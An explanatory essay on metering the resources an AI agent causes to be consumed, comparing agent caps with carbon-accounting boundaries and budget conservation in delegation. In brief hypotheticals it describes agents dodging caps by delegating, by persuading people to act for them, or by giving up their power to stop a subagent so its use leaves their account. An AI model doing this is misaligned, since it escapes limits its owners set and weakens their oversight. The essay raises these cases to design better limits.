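# Measuring the resources an AI agent causes to be consumed

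## Why a limit on an agent's own consumption may limit little

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps to complete a task. To book a trip or repair a program, it makes a plan, calls software tools, reads the results, pays for services if its owner allows it, and sometimes starts other agents to do part of the work. All of this uses resources: computing time, electricity, money, and the time of people who answer the agent's questions or check its results.

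Many people who run agents cap some of these resources. The simplest cap covers direct consumption, which is what the agent itself uses up by running. Indirect consumption is what other agents, people, firms or machines use up in connection with the agent's actions, and it is much harder to see. Carbon accountants have struggled with the same difficulty for over twenty years, since they began to separate a company's own emissions from those of its suppliers and customers. It is still unclear whether anyone can count an agent's indirect consumption precisely enough to limit it.

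### Caps, penalties and what they are for

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose formal contracts that fix an agent's task, tools and budgets. Their table of common resources, which gives an idea of what an operator can meter, lists tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, seconds of computing time, and external spending in dollars. Each resource *i* has a budget *b*ᵢ, and the agent's consumption so far, *c*ᵢ, must satisfy *c*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ. Using up any one budget ends the contract. The table does not include energy or people's time.

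A penalty on consumption discourages an agent from consuming more but doesn't set a maximum. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of attempts to build AI that changes the world as little as possible, gives the usual form as V − μP, where V is the value of completing the task, P is the penalty, and μ is the weight given to the penalty. Suppose P is the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) and μ is 1. The agent then keeps consuming as long as another GPU-hour adds more than 1 to V, so it may consume any amount if the task is valuable enough. A cap limits the total however valuable the task is, but it gives the agent no reason to use less than the cap allows. If the cap is 50 GPU-hours, using 49 is as good as using 10.

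Naiff and Goel's worry about penalties is how to choose μ. If μ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent may do harm. An operator can start high and lower μ until the agent completes the task, but this assumes that some value of μ makes the agent useful without making it harmful. The number in a cap is at least easier to interpret than μ.

Caps serve two purposes that should be kept separate, and the first is to control costs. Ye and Tan describe a team whose research system had no budget limit or cost monitoring. Two of its four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, and ran up a $47,000 bill. Users often complain of smaller versions of this problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, found that 15.4% of user reports concerned agents that kept running without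 meaningful progress, and another 9.1% concerned agents that used more than the user expected. One user had watched an agent call a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents overspend. Another 4.5% of the reports concerned agents that stopped too early, a problem that a tight cap could make worse.

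Caps do seem to reduce an agent's own token use. Ye and Tan ran agents on 70 programming problems twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use was 3,461 tokens with the cap and 34,606 without it. The success rate was also lower with the cap, at 52.9% compared with 60.0%. That difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems is a small sample for detecting a loss of that size. The capped agents also received running reminders of their remaining budget, so the saving can't be credited to the cap alone.

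The other purpose is to limit what an agent can bring about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase in its path. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they cannot list in advance everything else the robot might damage. One suggestion in the paper is to penalise "change to the environment" in general, or to give the agent a limited "budget" of impact. The paper mentions the budget only briefly, and most later work on impact measures, which are formulas that score how much an agent changes the world, has used penalties. The paper also recognises that someone has to define "change to the environment", which is difficult. A spinning fan, for example, is either constant or constantly changing, depending on how a designer represents the state of the room.

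A resource cap seems to avoid that obstacle, because GPU-hours can be counted without a theory of spinning fans. The LessWrong forum's entry *task goal* describes a similar idea. It defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Its example is the broomstick in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, which is ordered to fill a cauldron. If the broomstick maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, it never stops, because its cameras might be faulty and one more bucket always raises that probability slightly. The workshop floods as a result. If the order is instead to get the cauldron 90% full with 95% probability, the broomstick can stop once it meets that target.

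In the cartoon, though, when Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick, it repairs itself and begins making subagents (agents that another agent starts or instructs to do part of its task). The subagents keep pouring water, so a limit on the first broomstick's own effort would not have prevented the flood.

### The archive job

This invented example illustrates the difficulty and will serve for all the later definitions. Agent A has to make an archive of scanned documents searchable, under a cap of 50 GPU-hours. A uses 10 GPU-hours to plan the work and assemble the result. It starts a subagent, B, which uses 30 GPU-hours to transcribe the scans. It hires a firm, C, which uses 40 to build the search index. C buys some of the processing from a supplier, D, which uses 20 and never deals with A. Volunteers spend 15 hours checking the transcriptions.

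| What the meter covers | GPU-hours | Against a cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | within |
| A and B | 40 | within |
| A, B and C | 80 | over |
| A, B, C and D | 100 | over |

The agent directly consumes 10 GPU-hours, a fifth of the cap, but the whole chain consumes 100, twice the cap. The work is the same in every row, so whether the agent stays within the cap depends only on which consumption is counted. No row includes the volunteers' time, which isn't measured in GPU-hours.

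A need not have been evading anything. Hiring C may simply have been the sensible way to get an index built.

### The argument for counting the rest

The case for a wider meter goes like this:

1. A cap exists to bound what happens for the sake of the task.
2. An agent can get the same result through other parties' consumption.
3. A cap on direct consumption sets no bound on that part.
4. So a cap has to count indirect consumption.

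Premise 1 is false of many caps. If A's owner cares only about cost, for example, a dollar limit on everything A may spend is enough. The owner pays for the machines that run A and B and also pays C's invoice, which must cover, at least in the long run, whatever C paid D. The limit therefore applies to all four parties without anyone having to measure what D uses. It doesn't cover the volunteers, and it wouldn't fully cover a free trial or a service that C sells below cost, but that doesn't matter to an owner who only wants a small bill.

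Someone who wants to bound what A can bring about will find premise 1 closer to the truth, but a small amount of consumption can still have a large effect. Amodei and colleagues, criticising a different measure, describe an agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Pressing it would take almost no computing time. Even a limit based on a perfect count of everything used up along the chain would bound only effort. It would rule out effects that need a lot of work and leave other safeguards to prevent disasters that need little. Such a limit would still be useful, since large projects, including most ways of gathering power or building more machines, need a lot of work.

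Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and delegation is routine. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI models on accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, about 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in only 12 to 13% of runs. The models that delegated most did not gain the most from the software that let them delegate, and the study attributes heavy delegation to the models' preference. Consumption can therefore move from an agent to its subagents even when no cap encourages it, and without much benefit to the task.

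An agent can also cause resources to be consumed without using subagents. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can foresee their own spending, distinguishes between internal and external budgets. The internal budget covers the computing used for the model's own reasoning, while the external budget covers costs the agent commits to in its environment, such as warehouse stock or a line of credit. A's order to C belongs in the external budget. An agent may also get help without paying for it. Naiff and Goel point out that a restricted agent could persuade a person to act on its behalf.

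The phrase "the same result" in premise 2 is too strong. Delegating work takes some effort, in writing instructions and checking what comes back, and some work may not be possible to delegate successfully. But the argument does not need perfect substitution. In the archive job, nine tenths of the computing happens outside A, and a cap on A's own consumption misses all of that. This is a serious weakness even if the remaining tenth has to stay within A.

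Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute. A cap on direct consumption does bound total consumption if each unit of direct use can cause only a bounded amount of consumption elsewhere. The useful measure here is the amplification factor, which is total consumption, direct and indirect, divided by direct consumption. For the archive job it is 100/10 = 10, so for each GPU-hour that A uses, B, C and D use nine more.

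If an operator knew that the factor could never exceed *k*, a direct cap of *L* would hold the total to at most *kL*. With *k* = 10, a direct cap of 50 lets the total reach 500. To keep the total at 50, the operator would have to set the direct cap at 5, and A, which used 10, would have hit it halfway through. That cap would also block harmless jobs, such as a task that A could do entirely alone for 20 GPU-hours, well under the intended 50.

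Whether such a *k* exists depends on what the agent can reach. An agent in a sealed test environment, with no network and no money, has a factor of exactly 1, so a cap on its direct consumption is enough. If A may make one outside call for each GPU-hour it uses itself, and the service cuts off every call at 2 GPU-hours, the factor cannot exceed 3. An order to a firm like C has no such ceiling, because a few hundred words can start an afternoon's work or a year's.

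Limiting A's spending can bound the resources it causes to be consumed, even when limiting its own computing does not. If A has $100 to spend and nobody sells a GPU-hour for less than $2, A can buy at most 50 GPU-hours, however short its orders are. Limiting spending is probably the easiest partial substitute for counting the resources, but the bound fails for anything A gets free or below the assumed price.

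Chains of helpers make the factor harder to bound. Suppose that each GPU-hour anyone uses leads others to use *r* more, that those lead to *r*² more, and so on. The total for each direct GPU-hour is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. An *r* of 0.9 gives a factor of 10. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit unless the chain ends. The $47,000 loop looks like a case of this, with each request for clarification drawing another of roughly the same size. In the archive job, A's 10 GPU-hours led to 70 at B and C, or seven for each of A's, and those led to 20 at D. The total stayed finite because D used no helpers. The factor of 10 for that job therefore doesn't limit the factor for the next one.

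An agent can exceed even a direct cap. Ye and Tan note that an operator learns how many tokens a model has used only after each call returns, and in one of their trials the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore calls for enforcement that predicts an agent's use and intervenes before the budget runs out. The operator's own meter records this kind of overrun, but it does not record D's 20 GPU-hours.

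Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because an operator might prevent an agent from consuming resources indirectly instead of metering that consumption. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, forbids an agent to start subagents or acquire resources without explicit authorisation. An agent that does delegate must ensure that all subagents and third parties, and their subagents in turn, work under the same agreed scope, which must include a time after which work stops and can include a maximum cost.

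In the archive job, with a maximum of 50 GPU-hours, "the same scope" could mean that each party works under its own maximum of 50. A with 10, B with 30, C with 40 and D with 20 would then all comply, although the total is 100, and a fourth helper could add 50 more. If it means one maximum for all of them together, somebody has to add up what they use. The usual method is budget conservation, the rule that an agent's own consumption plus the budgets it hands on never exceeds the budget it received, which already counts indirect consumption. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes resource limits as turning into an authorisation boundary for agents that delegate. This seems right, because an agent's budget is also a grant of permission once it can delegate work.

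The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out a new note that the model should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This is a sensible rule, and it plainly covers an A that hires C to evade the cap. It is much less clear what the rule implies for an A that hires C because C builds better indexes, even though the GPU-hours are the same in both cases.

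A cap needs to count indirect consumption only if it is meant to limit what an agent can bring about and the agent can call on parties whose response to its requests has no known upper limit. An agent with web access, a payment card and permission to hire meets the second condition, but a coding assistant in a sealed container does not.

### What a precise limit has to settle

"Count indirect consumption" is not yet a rule that anyone could apply to A. A usable limit needs an answer to each of these questions:

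- Whose consumption counts? B exists only because A started it, while C is a business with other customers. If B counts as part of A, direct consumption is 40 instead of 10, and the amplification factor drops from 10 to 2.5 with no change in the work.
- How far does the count go? D is one step beyond anyone A dealt with. Behind D stand a power station and a chip factory.
- In what unit? The volunteers' 15 hours have no obvious equivalent in GPU-hours, and leaving them out makes unpaid labour free.
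- Compared with what? If C's machines would have run the same 40 hours for another customer, A may have caused less than the table suggests.
- Divided how? D's 20 GPU-hours could go on A's account, on C's or on both, and if D's output also serves C's other customers, A's share might be smaller than 20.

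## Which helpers count as part of the agent

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions must first decide which operations count as theirs. One company may own part of a refinery, run a mine for somebody else and rent its offices. Accountants call the line between what counts as part of the company and what doesn't its organisational boundary. Measuring an agent's resource use requires a similar boundary, which separates the agent and the helpers that count as part of it from everyone else.

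### How companies draw the line

The usual rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership of businesses, governments and non-profit groups that began in 1998. The current edition of its Corporate Standard dates from 2004 and lets a company choose among three tests. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress report on the next edition, sets them out:

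- Under the equity-share test, a company counts an operation's emissions in proportion to how much of the operation it owns.
- Under the financial-control test, it counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct "with a view to gaining economic benefits". A company can have this control while owning less than half.
- Under the operational-control test, it counts all the emissions of any operation where it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies".

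Suppose firms X and Y share a plant that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. X owns 60% and includes the plant in its consolidated financial statements. Y owns 40% and has full authority over how the plant runs.

| Test | X counts (tonnes) | Y counts (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 600 | 400 |
| Financial control | 1,000 | 0 |
| Operational control | 0 | 1,000 |

Emissions outside the boundary can still appear in a company's report, because the standard sorts emissions into three classes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources inside the boundary, such as the company's own boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach*, a guide to the standard, gives the example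 of a joint venture over which a company lacks financial control. The company leaves the venture's emissions out of its own Scopes 1 and 2 and reports its share of them in Scope 3, with its other investments.

The 2004 edition requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 but makes Scope 3 optional. An emission that moves outside a company's boundary can therefore go unreported. The planned revision would close most of this gap by requiring companies to report at least 95% of the Scope 3 emissions the rules cover.

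The revision would also drop the equity-share test. GHG Protocol notes that only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, had used it. Companies would have to use one of the control tests, preferably financial control. Emissions from an operation that a company partly owns but doesn't control would go into Scope 3, in proportion to its stake. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028. Until then companies can still use all three tests.

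### When the work moves and nothing else does

Cloud computing shows the main weakness of this system. Suppose a firm runs its own servers, and generating their electricity emits 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which the firm reports under Scope 2. The firm then sells the servers to a cloud company and rents them back. The servers do the same work on the same electricity, but the 400 tonnes now fall under the cloud company's Scope 2 and the firm's Scope 3. If the firm reports only the two compulsory scopes, it seems to have cut its emissions by 400 tonnes.

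Leasing has the same effect. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 16 July record a concern from one member of the group revising the standard that companies can reduce their reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, "despite no change in the underlying emissions".

The GHG Protocol working group has three options for deciding when a company should count a leased asset as its own. The first is to count the asset if the lease appears on the company's balance sheet, but financial accounting exempts short and low-value leases, so a company could leave out a machine it runs every day. The second is to count any asset the company has the right to use. The third is to let the decision depend on which control test the company has chosen. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 4 August give the final result of a poll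 on these options. Out of 49 votes, 14 were for the first option, 11 for the second and 16 for the third, and 8 were abstentions.

A separate proposal would fix comparisons over time. A company that outsourced an activity would also move that activity's emissions to the new scope in its base year, the earlier year against which it measures progress. In the August poll, 19 of 36 members supported making this a requirement and another 11 supported making it a recommendation. The cloud tenant would then move 400 tonnes from Scope 2 to Scope 3 in its base year too, and the apparent saving would disappear. But this wouldn't help an investor compare the tenant with a rival that kept its own servers, or help with an agent's cap, which applies to a single job and has no base year to correct.

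### A test for agent limits

*What is GHG Accounting?* (Gillenwater, 2025) proposes five principles. The first is that a boundary should extend far enough to make totals comparable between a company that outsources as much as it can and one that does as much as it can itself. For each industry, a working group would list the physical processes that count. Every company in the industry would then include those processes, whether it carried them out or paid someone else to.

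The list would include roughly the activities that the most self-sufficient company in the industry carries out itself. In Gillenwater's example, a grower's cotton ends up in socks that people wash in hot water. The grower wouldn't count the gas that heats the water, because no cotton grower would plausibly go into the business of running water heaters.

This principle is fairly loose. It applies within one industry and requires only that corporate structure not significantly bias the totals. A cap on an agent needs a stricter test, because a small bias can decide whether a job is within the cap or over it. Under that test, called here the outsourcing-neutrality test, the account must show the same total whether A does the work or delegates it, provided the job uses the same resources either way.

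Suppose A does the whole archive job itself and uses 100 GPU-hours, the same total that A, B, C and D used in the original version. A meter on A alone would read 100 when A does everything and 10 when it delegates, so direct metering fails the test. Under a cap of 50 GPU-hours, A would exceed the limit if it did all the work itself but not if it delegated.

Now suppose the account includes every helper that A controls, and that this means B but not C or D. The original job then comes to 40 GPU-hours instead of 100, so the account fails again, although A can now pass work to B or take it back without changing the total. Hiring C still lowers the total. If A had started another subagent to do the work of C and D, the total would have been 100 and the job would have broken the cap. A cap that counts only controlled helpers therefore rewards an agent for hiring a firm instead of starting a subagent.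 This incentive is awkward because A's owner can probably read B's logs and probably can't read C's.

The test allows the total to change when the real consumption changes. Delegation itself consumes resources, for example when B reads documents that A has already read. If A could have done everything alone in 90 GPU-hours, a neutral account would show 90 for that version and 100 for the original.

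An account can leave out the kind of processing that D did and still be neutral, as long as it also leaves out that processing when A did it. The original job would then come to 80.

### Six kinds of helper

Applying the company tests to an agent takes some translation. A has no shareholders and owns nothing, so questions about property and money have to be about A's owner. The owner may run hundreds of other agents, though, and their consumption has no place in A's account. The account should therefore include only what a helper uses on A's task. With that restriction, the three tests become:

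- Ownership: does A's owner own the helper, or the machines it runs on?
- Financial control: does A or its owner set the helper's budget and get the benefit of its work?
- Operational control: can A or its owner direct how the helper works, including how much it uses, and stop it?

The draft revision would loosen the third test. Instead of "full authority", a company would need only the "power or practical ability" to direct or implement an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, particularly those that affect emissions. Legal ownership and formal authority would not matter. If several parties are involved, the one with the greatest power would have control.

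| Helper | Ownership | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A's model, started by A | in | in | in |
| Subagent with a vendor's instructions, on the owner's machines | in | in | unclear |
| Paid tool | out | out | usually out |
| Hired person | out | out | depends on supervision |
| Independent agent that accepts a request | out | out | out, if it can refuse |
| Script still running after A stops | in | in | depends on who can stop it |

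Under the tests, a copy of the same model counts as part of A because A started it on its owner's account, not because the two are alike. If C uses the same model, that copy is still C's. A rule based on resemblance would also be easy to get around, since A could start its subagents on a different model.

A subagent with its own instructions is harder to classify. Suppose a software vendor wrote B's instructions and A cannot change them, but A decides which scans B transcribes and can stop it at any time. B counts as part of the agent under the first two tests because it runs on the owner's machines and within the owner's budget. It does not count under the 2004 version of operational control, because A lacks full authority over B's policies. The total for the archive job is therefore 40 GPU-hours with B included and 10 without it.

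A member of the working group raised the company version of this case, in which one party sets the policies and another manages the daily work. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 3 March, the secretariat replied that all parties need to use the same approach, or they may count the emissions twice or not at all. A shared approach is sensible, but it doesn't settle which party has control. The draft's emphasis on activities that affect emissions is more useful for deciding that. If A decides how many pages B transcribes, A probably has more influence over the 30 GPU-hours than the vendor does, so B belongs in A's account.

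When A pays for a tool, such as a transcription service that charges by the page, it buys a result and can't tell the seller how to run the machines, so all three tests normally leave the tool out. If A instead rents a bare machine for an hour and runs its own program on it, the operational control test counts that hour as A's, because A directs everything the machine does even though the seller still owns it. This difference applies even though the two purchases could consume the same number of GPU-hours. As in the leasing dispute, a rule based on balance sheets would probably leave out an hour's rental, while a rule based on the right to use the machine would include it.

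The first two tests exclude a hired person, because A can't own the person and paying a fee doesn't let A direct their finances. The operational control test depends on how closely A supervises. The person's working time looks like part of A's operation if A assigns each page, prescribes the method and checks the result, but not if A asks for a checked archive by Friday and the person decides how to do it. Payment doesn't affect this test, so the volunteers' 15 hours in the archive job could count as A's if A organised the checking in enough detail.

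An independent agent belongs to somebody else, has its own budget and can turn A down. All three tests seem to exclude it, even if it accepts A's request and spends a week on it. The draft wording makes this less certain, because AI agents built to be helpful may accept nearly every request. If another agent does whatever A asks, A can in practice direct it without having any authority over it, so the draft test might include that agent although the 2004 test would not. If twenty agents can all direct it equally well, none of them has the greatest power.

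The last case is a script that keeps running after A stops. Say A writes one that rebuilds the index every night and uses half a GPU-hour each time. Over a year it uses 182.5 GPU-hours, more than the whole archive job. It runs on the owner's machines, at the owner's expense and for the owner's benefit, so the first two tests include it. A can no longer direct or stop it. The owner can, but only if they know the script exists.

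Carbon accounting has a similar gap. In the March meeting, a member asked how to treat a change in operational control partway through a reporting year, and GHG Protocol's secretariat said the subgroup had not yet discussed it. For an agent, a simple solution is to add the script's expected use to A's total when A sets it up. This works only if the script has an end date, which is a good reason for the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec that delegated work must have a stopping time.

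### When control is partial

A's control over a helper can range from dictating its every step, to giving it a goal and a budget, to adjusting a few settings, to merely asking for something. The helper doesn't become part of A at any obvious point along this range, so a yes-or-no boundary looks arbitrary. The carbon accountants haven't found such a point either. Their working group provisionally decided that the definition of operational control should leave some room for judgement, backed by guidance. In July one member was still asking for clearer guidance on cases where a company can delegate its operational responsibilities, as an AI agent normally can.

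The usual reply is that an arbitrary line can still be useful if everyone applies it consistently. When X and Y use the same test for the plant they share, their figures add up to 1,000 tonnes. If X uses equity share and Y uses operational control, the total is 1,600, and if they swap tests, it is only 400. The standard also requires each company to apply its chosen policy at all levels of the organisation, according to the summary in Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2025). An agent's owner could similarly fix the line before a job starts and keep it the same for every job.

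This is a good reply for reporting, but a cap gives an agent more reason to get around the rule about which helpers count. A company needs months and a team of lawyers to restructure itself around an accounting rule, whereas an agent can reassign work in seconds. Suppose A's account includes any helper A can stop. A could then start B and give up its power to stop B. This would take B's 30 GPU-hours off A's account and leave B running with less supervision.

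The rule therefore has to depend on how a helper began as well as who controls it now. If A started a helper, the helper should stay in A's account even after A stops controlling it. This rule covers the vendor's subagent and the leftover script, but not C, D or the independent agent, since A started none of them. It is also easier to apply than a rule that requires a formal definition of a subagent, which is difficult to produce.

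So even a well-drawn control boundary fails the outsourcing-neutrality test, because 60 of the archive job's 100 GPU-hours fall outside any plausible version of it. Companies report emissions outside their own boundary as Scope 3, and an agent's account could have a similar second category. It would list 40 GPU-hours for A and the helpers that count as part of it, and 60 for everyone else. If the owner decided that B was not part of A, the figures would be 10 and 90. The total is 100 in both cases, so a cap on it is equally strict wherever the owner draws the line. The line still affects how the owner can enforce the cap, because the owner can meter B directly but has to get the other figures from C and D.

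## Budgets that are divided when work is delegated

If A's owner can meter both A and B, the owner can put an exact limit on their combined use, even if B starts subagents of its own. The owner treats A's cap as a stock of GPU-hours that A can use or give away, and subtracts whatever A gives to B from A's stock. This method, called budget conservation, works for any number of agents as long as one system can meter them all.

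AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP01 Design specialized agents with explicit resource boundaries*, a guidance page for people who build agents on Amazon's cloud, lists delegating without a time, retry or token budget as a common mistake. AWS tells developers to pass the remaining time, tokens and retries to every subagent, because otherwise the total cost is "unbounded regardless of what the top-level agent promises". An agent that starts several subagents also has to divide what remains among them instead of giving each the full amount.

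### The rule and its proof

Let b(X) be the budget that agent X receives and c(X) the amount that X uses by its own running. Budget conservation requires, for every agent and separately for every resource,

c(X) + Σ b(Y) ≤ b(X),

where the sum runs over all the subagents Y that X starts.

The owner wants to know whether this keeps the whole tree of agents within the first agent's budget. Let t(X) be the total that X and everything below it use. The proof that t(X) ≤ b(X) works upwards from the bottom of the tree:

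1. An agent with no subagents uses only c(X), and the rule requires c(X) ≤ b(X). So t(X) ≤ b(X).
2. Take an agent X whose subagents all satisfy t(Y) ≤ b(Y). Then t(X) = c(X) + Σ t(Y) ≤ c(X) + Σ b(Y) ≤ b(X).
3. Step 2 covers the agents just above the bottom, then the agents above those, and so on up to the first agent.

In the archive job, b(A) = 50, c(A) = 10 and b(B) = 30. Since c(A) + b(B) = 40, A has kept to the rule and has 10 GPU-hours left. Suppose B uses 14 GPU-hours itself and starts two subagents with budgets of 8 each. Since 14 + 8 + 8 = 30, B has kept to the rule too. A doesn't need any information about B's subagents, because each agent only has to check its own sum.

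When a budget is divided, the amplification factor doesn't affect the limit on total use. A could use 1 GPU-hour and delegate the other 49, which is a factor of 50, and the total would still be at most 50 GPU-hours.

The term c(X) is easy to leave out of the rule. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for a group of agents that write software. It first requires only that the subagents' budgets fit within the parent's. The induction then gives t(X) ≤ c(X) + b(X), which is too weak to keep the total within b(X), so the paper adds what the parent itself uses to the rule. Without that term, the possible excess grows with each level of delegation. Suppose A has a budget of 50 and gives B 50, and B gives its own subagent 50. No agent has handed out more than it received,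 but if each of the three uses its full budget, the total is 150.

Ye and Tan use the weaker form in their rule for subcontracts. They separately require total consumption to stay within the overall budget, and they suggest holding back 10 to 15% for coordination and surprises. With a cap of 50 GPU-hours, the reserve would be 5 to 7.5 GPU-hours, less than the 10 that A uses.

Talluri and colleagues check the rule before the first call to a model. Their program takes the planned tree of agents, each with a budget for rounds of work, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs, and rejects the plan if any sum is too large. If A plans to use 10 GPU-hours and give B 45, such a check rejects the plan before A has used anything. It would also reject the team's own illustration, in which the budgets of three subagents add up to 30 rounds and 100 tool calls. That is the coordinating agent's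 whole budget, so under the corrected rule it would have no rounds or tool calls for its own work.

A check before the run covers only the delegations already planned. If A decides halfway through to start another subagent, that needs a new check. The proof also assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount of the resource, which is rarely true of calls to a language model. If the amounts vary randomly, the proof guarantees only that the average total stays within the budget. Talluri and colleagues add an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget by a given amount. With their figures of 50 steps and at most 6,000 tokens a step, the bound is about 1 in 67,000 for an overrun of 100,000 tokens, but 89% for an overrun of 10,000 tokens.

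The rule suits resources that add up, such as GPU-hours, tokens and dollars. Elapsed time doesn't add up when subagents work in parallel, since two that each run for an hour side by side take one hour in total. Adding their times is safe but stricter than necessary.

### Resource containers and gas

Two older systems already charged resources to whoever the work was for. Operating systems usually charge computing time to processes, which are running programs. But one process may serve many customers at once. Banga (1998) gives the example of a process that manages many network connections and can't properly divide resources among them. *Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) proposed a separate account, called a container. The system charges resources to the container, whichever process does the work.

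For agents, a container for the archive job would include B's 30 GPU-hours because B did that work for the job. If B also transcribed scans for somebody else, the GPU-hours for that work would go into a different container.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called contracts, divides budgets much as an agent system should. A user who starts a contract sets a limit on "gas", the unit in which the network charges for computation. When the contract calls a second contract, it passes on some of its remaining gas, and the second contract returns what it doesn't use. Under a rule introduced in 2016, a contract can pass on at most 63/64 of the gas it has left. A contract with 64,000 units can therefore pass on up to 63,000, which leaves it at least 1,000 to finish its own work. If the second contract runs out of gas, the network undoes that contract's changes but doesn't refund the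 gas it used.

Ethereum can enforce this limit exactly, because the network calculates the price of each operation and deducts it before carrying out the operation. Nobody can do quite the same for a language model, because the number of tokens in an answer depends on what the model writes.

### Why agents overrun a correctly divided budget

Ye and Tan tested conservation on 50 research topics from technology, science, business, health and society. A coordinating program divided a budget of 100,000 tokens among three agents. One researched the topic, another analysed the findings, and a third wrote the report. The agents also had limits on individual tools, such as six web searches for the researcher. For comparison, the same three agents worked without limits.

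In all 50 capped trials, the three budgets added up to no more than the total. The program enforced this limit whenever it assigned a budget, so a violation would have meant a fault in the program. The result confirms that the accounting works but does not show whether agents stay within their budgets.

In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. The monitor acts only between steps, so it let the agent begin its last step while the agent's total was still below 40,000, and that step must have used more than 16,000. If the other two agents had received the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the three would have used 116,000 in total, even though every allocation followed the rule.

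If no step can use more than *m*, a monitor that acts between steps keeps the total use of an agent with budget *L* below *L* + *m*. An operator who knows *m* can keep the total within *L* by stopping the agent at *L* − *m*. If *n* agents work at once, the overshoots can add up to *nm*. If nobody knows *m*, the operator can use the budget to prevent the next step but not to limit the current one.

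*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, dating from 2023 to 2026. One user lost about $2,150. In another case, the component that observed the agents sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for them.

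The full catalogue has 110 entries, including 47 that Khan added for reports of missing budget features, requests for them and borderline cases. Eleven entries concern delegation to several agents at once, and 27 concern repeated retries. These counts are rough, because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately, but most of the recorded problems don't seem to require delegation.

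The delegation cases often involve a race. Suppose A has 10 GPU-hours left and lets two subagents draw on them. Both check the balance, see 10, and start work that needs 10. Each check was correct when the subagent made it, but together they use 20. Khan reproduced this fault with ordinary Python code that ran several subagents at once, and it exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three versions written more carefully never did. One of them used a Python counter with a lock, which makes each subagent wait while another reads and updates the balance.

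Khan's own version uses the programming language Rust, which lets a programmer define a budget that the program can't copy. Splitting the budget uses up the original, and code that spends the original again won't compile. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock. With a single agent there is no race, and a four-line Python counter did just as well.

### Reserving the cost before a call

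Rust's protection against copying doesn't prevent the overshoot that Ye and Tan observed. To prevent it, Khan estimates the most a call could use and reserves that amount beforehand. If the budget can't cover the reservation, the call doesn't happen. After a call, any unused amount returns to the budget.

Khan compared this with other kinds of limit under a cap of $0.0054. The method that reserved first never exceeded the cap. Limits on the number of steps let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the cap, because they don't account for the cost of each step. Tools that added up dollars after each call allowed one call too many.

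However, a safe estimate is much higher than what a call usually uses. Khan's default sets aside four to six times what calls actually use. Suppose B does its transcription in 30 calls of 1 GPU-hour each and has to reserve 6 GPU-hours before every call. With a budget of 30, B can make 25 calls, after which it has 5 left and can't reserve the next 6. To finish, it needs a budget of 35, though it will use only 30. If B makes six calls at once, it has to reserve 36. A more precise estimate reserves almost exactly the right amount but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

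Reservation also needs a reliable maximum. Many models, including most leading ones, write hidden reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this reasoning, but the usual limit on output length doesn't cover it. For such models, Khan therefore recommends relying first on the provider's reasoning limits and using reservation as a backup.

### Ceilings on depth and irreversible effects

A delegated budget can limit more than computing. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget with six ceilings, one of which is on compute cost. The others limit how many levels deep delegation may go, how many irreversible effects the agents may cause, how sensitive the data may be, how far agents may combine actions across domains, and the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the resources within an agent's reach could do. Software outside the model tracks all six, and a ceiling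 can only fall as work passes from one agent to the next.

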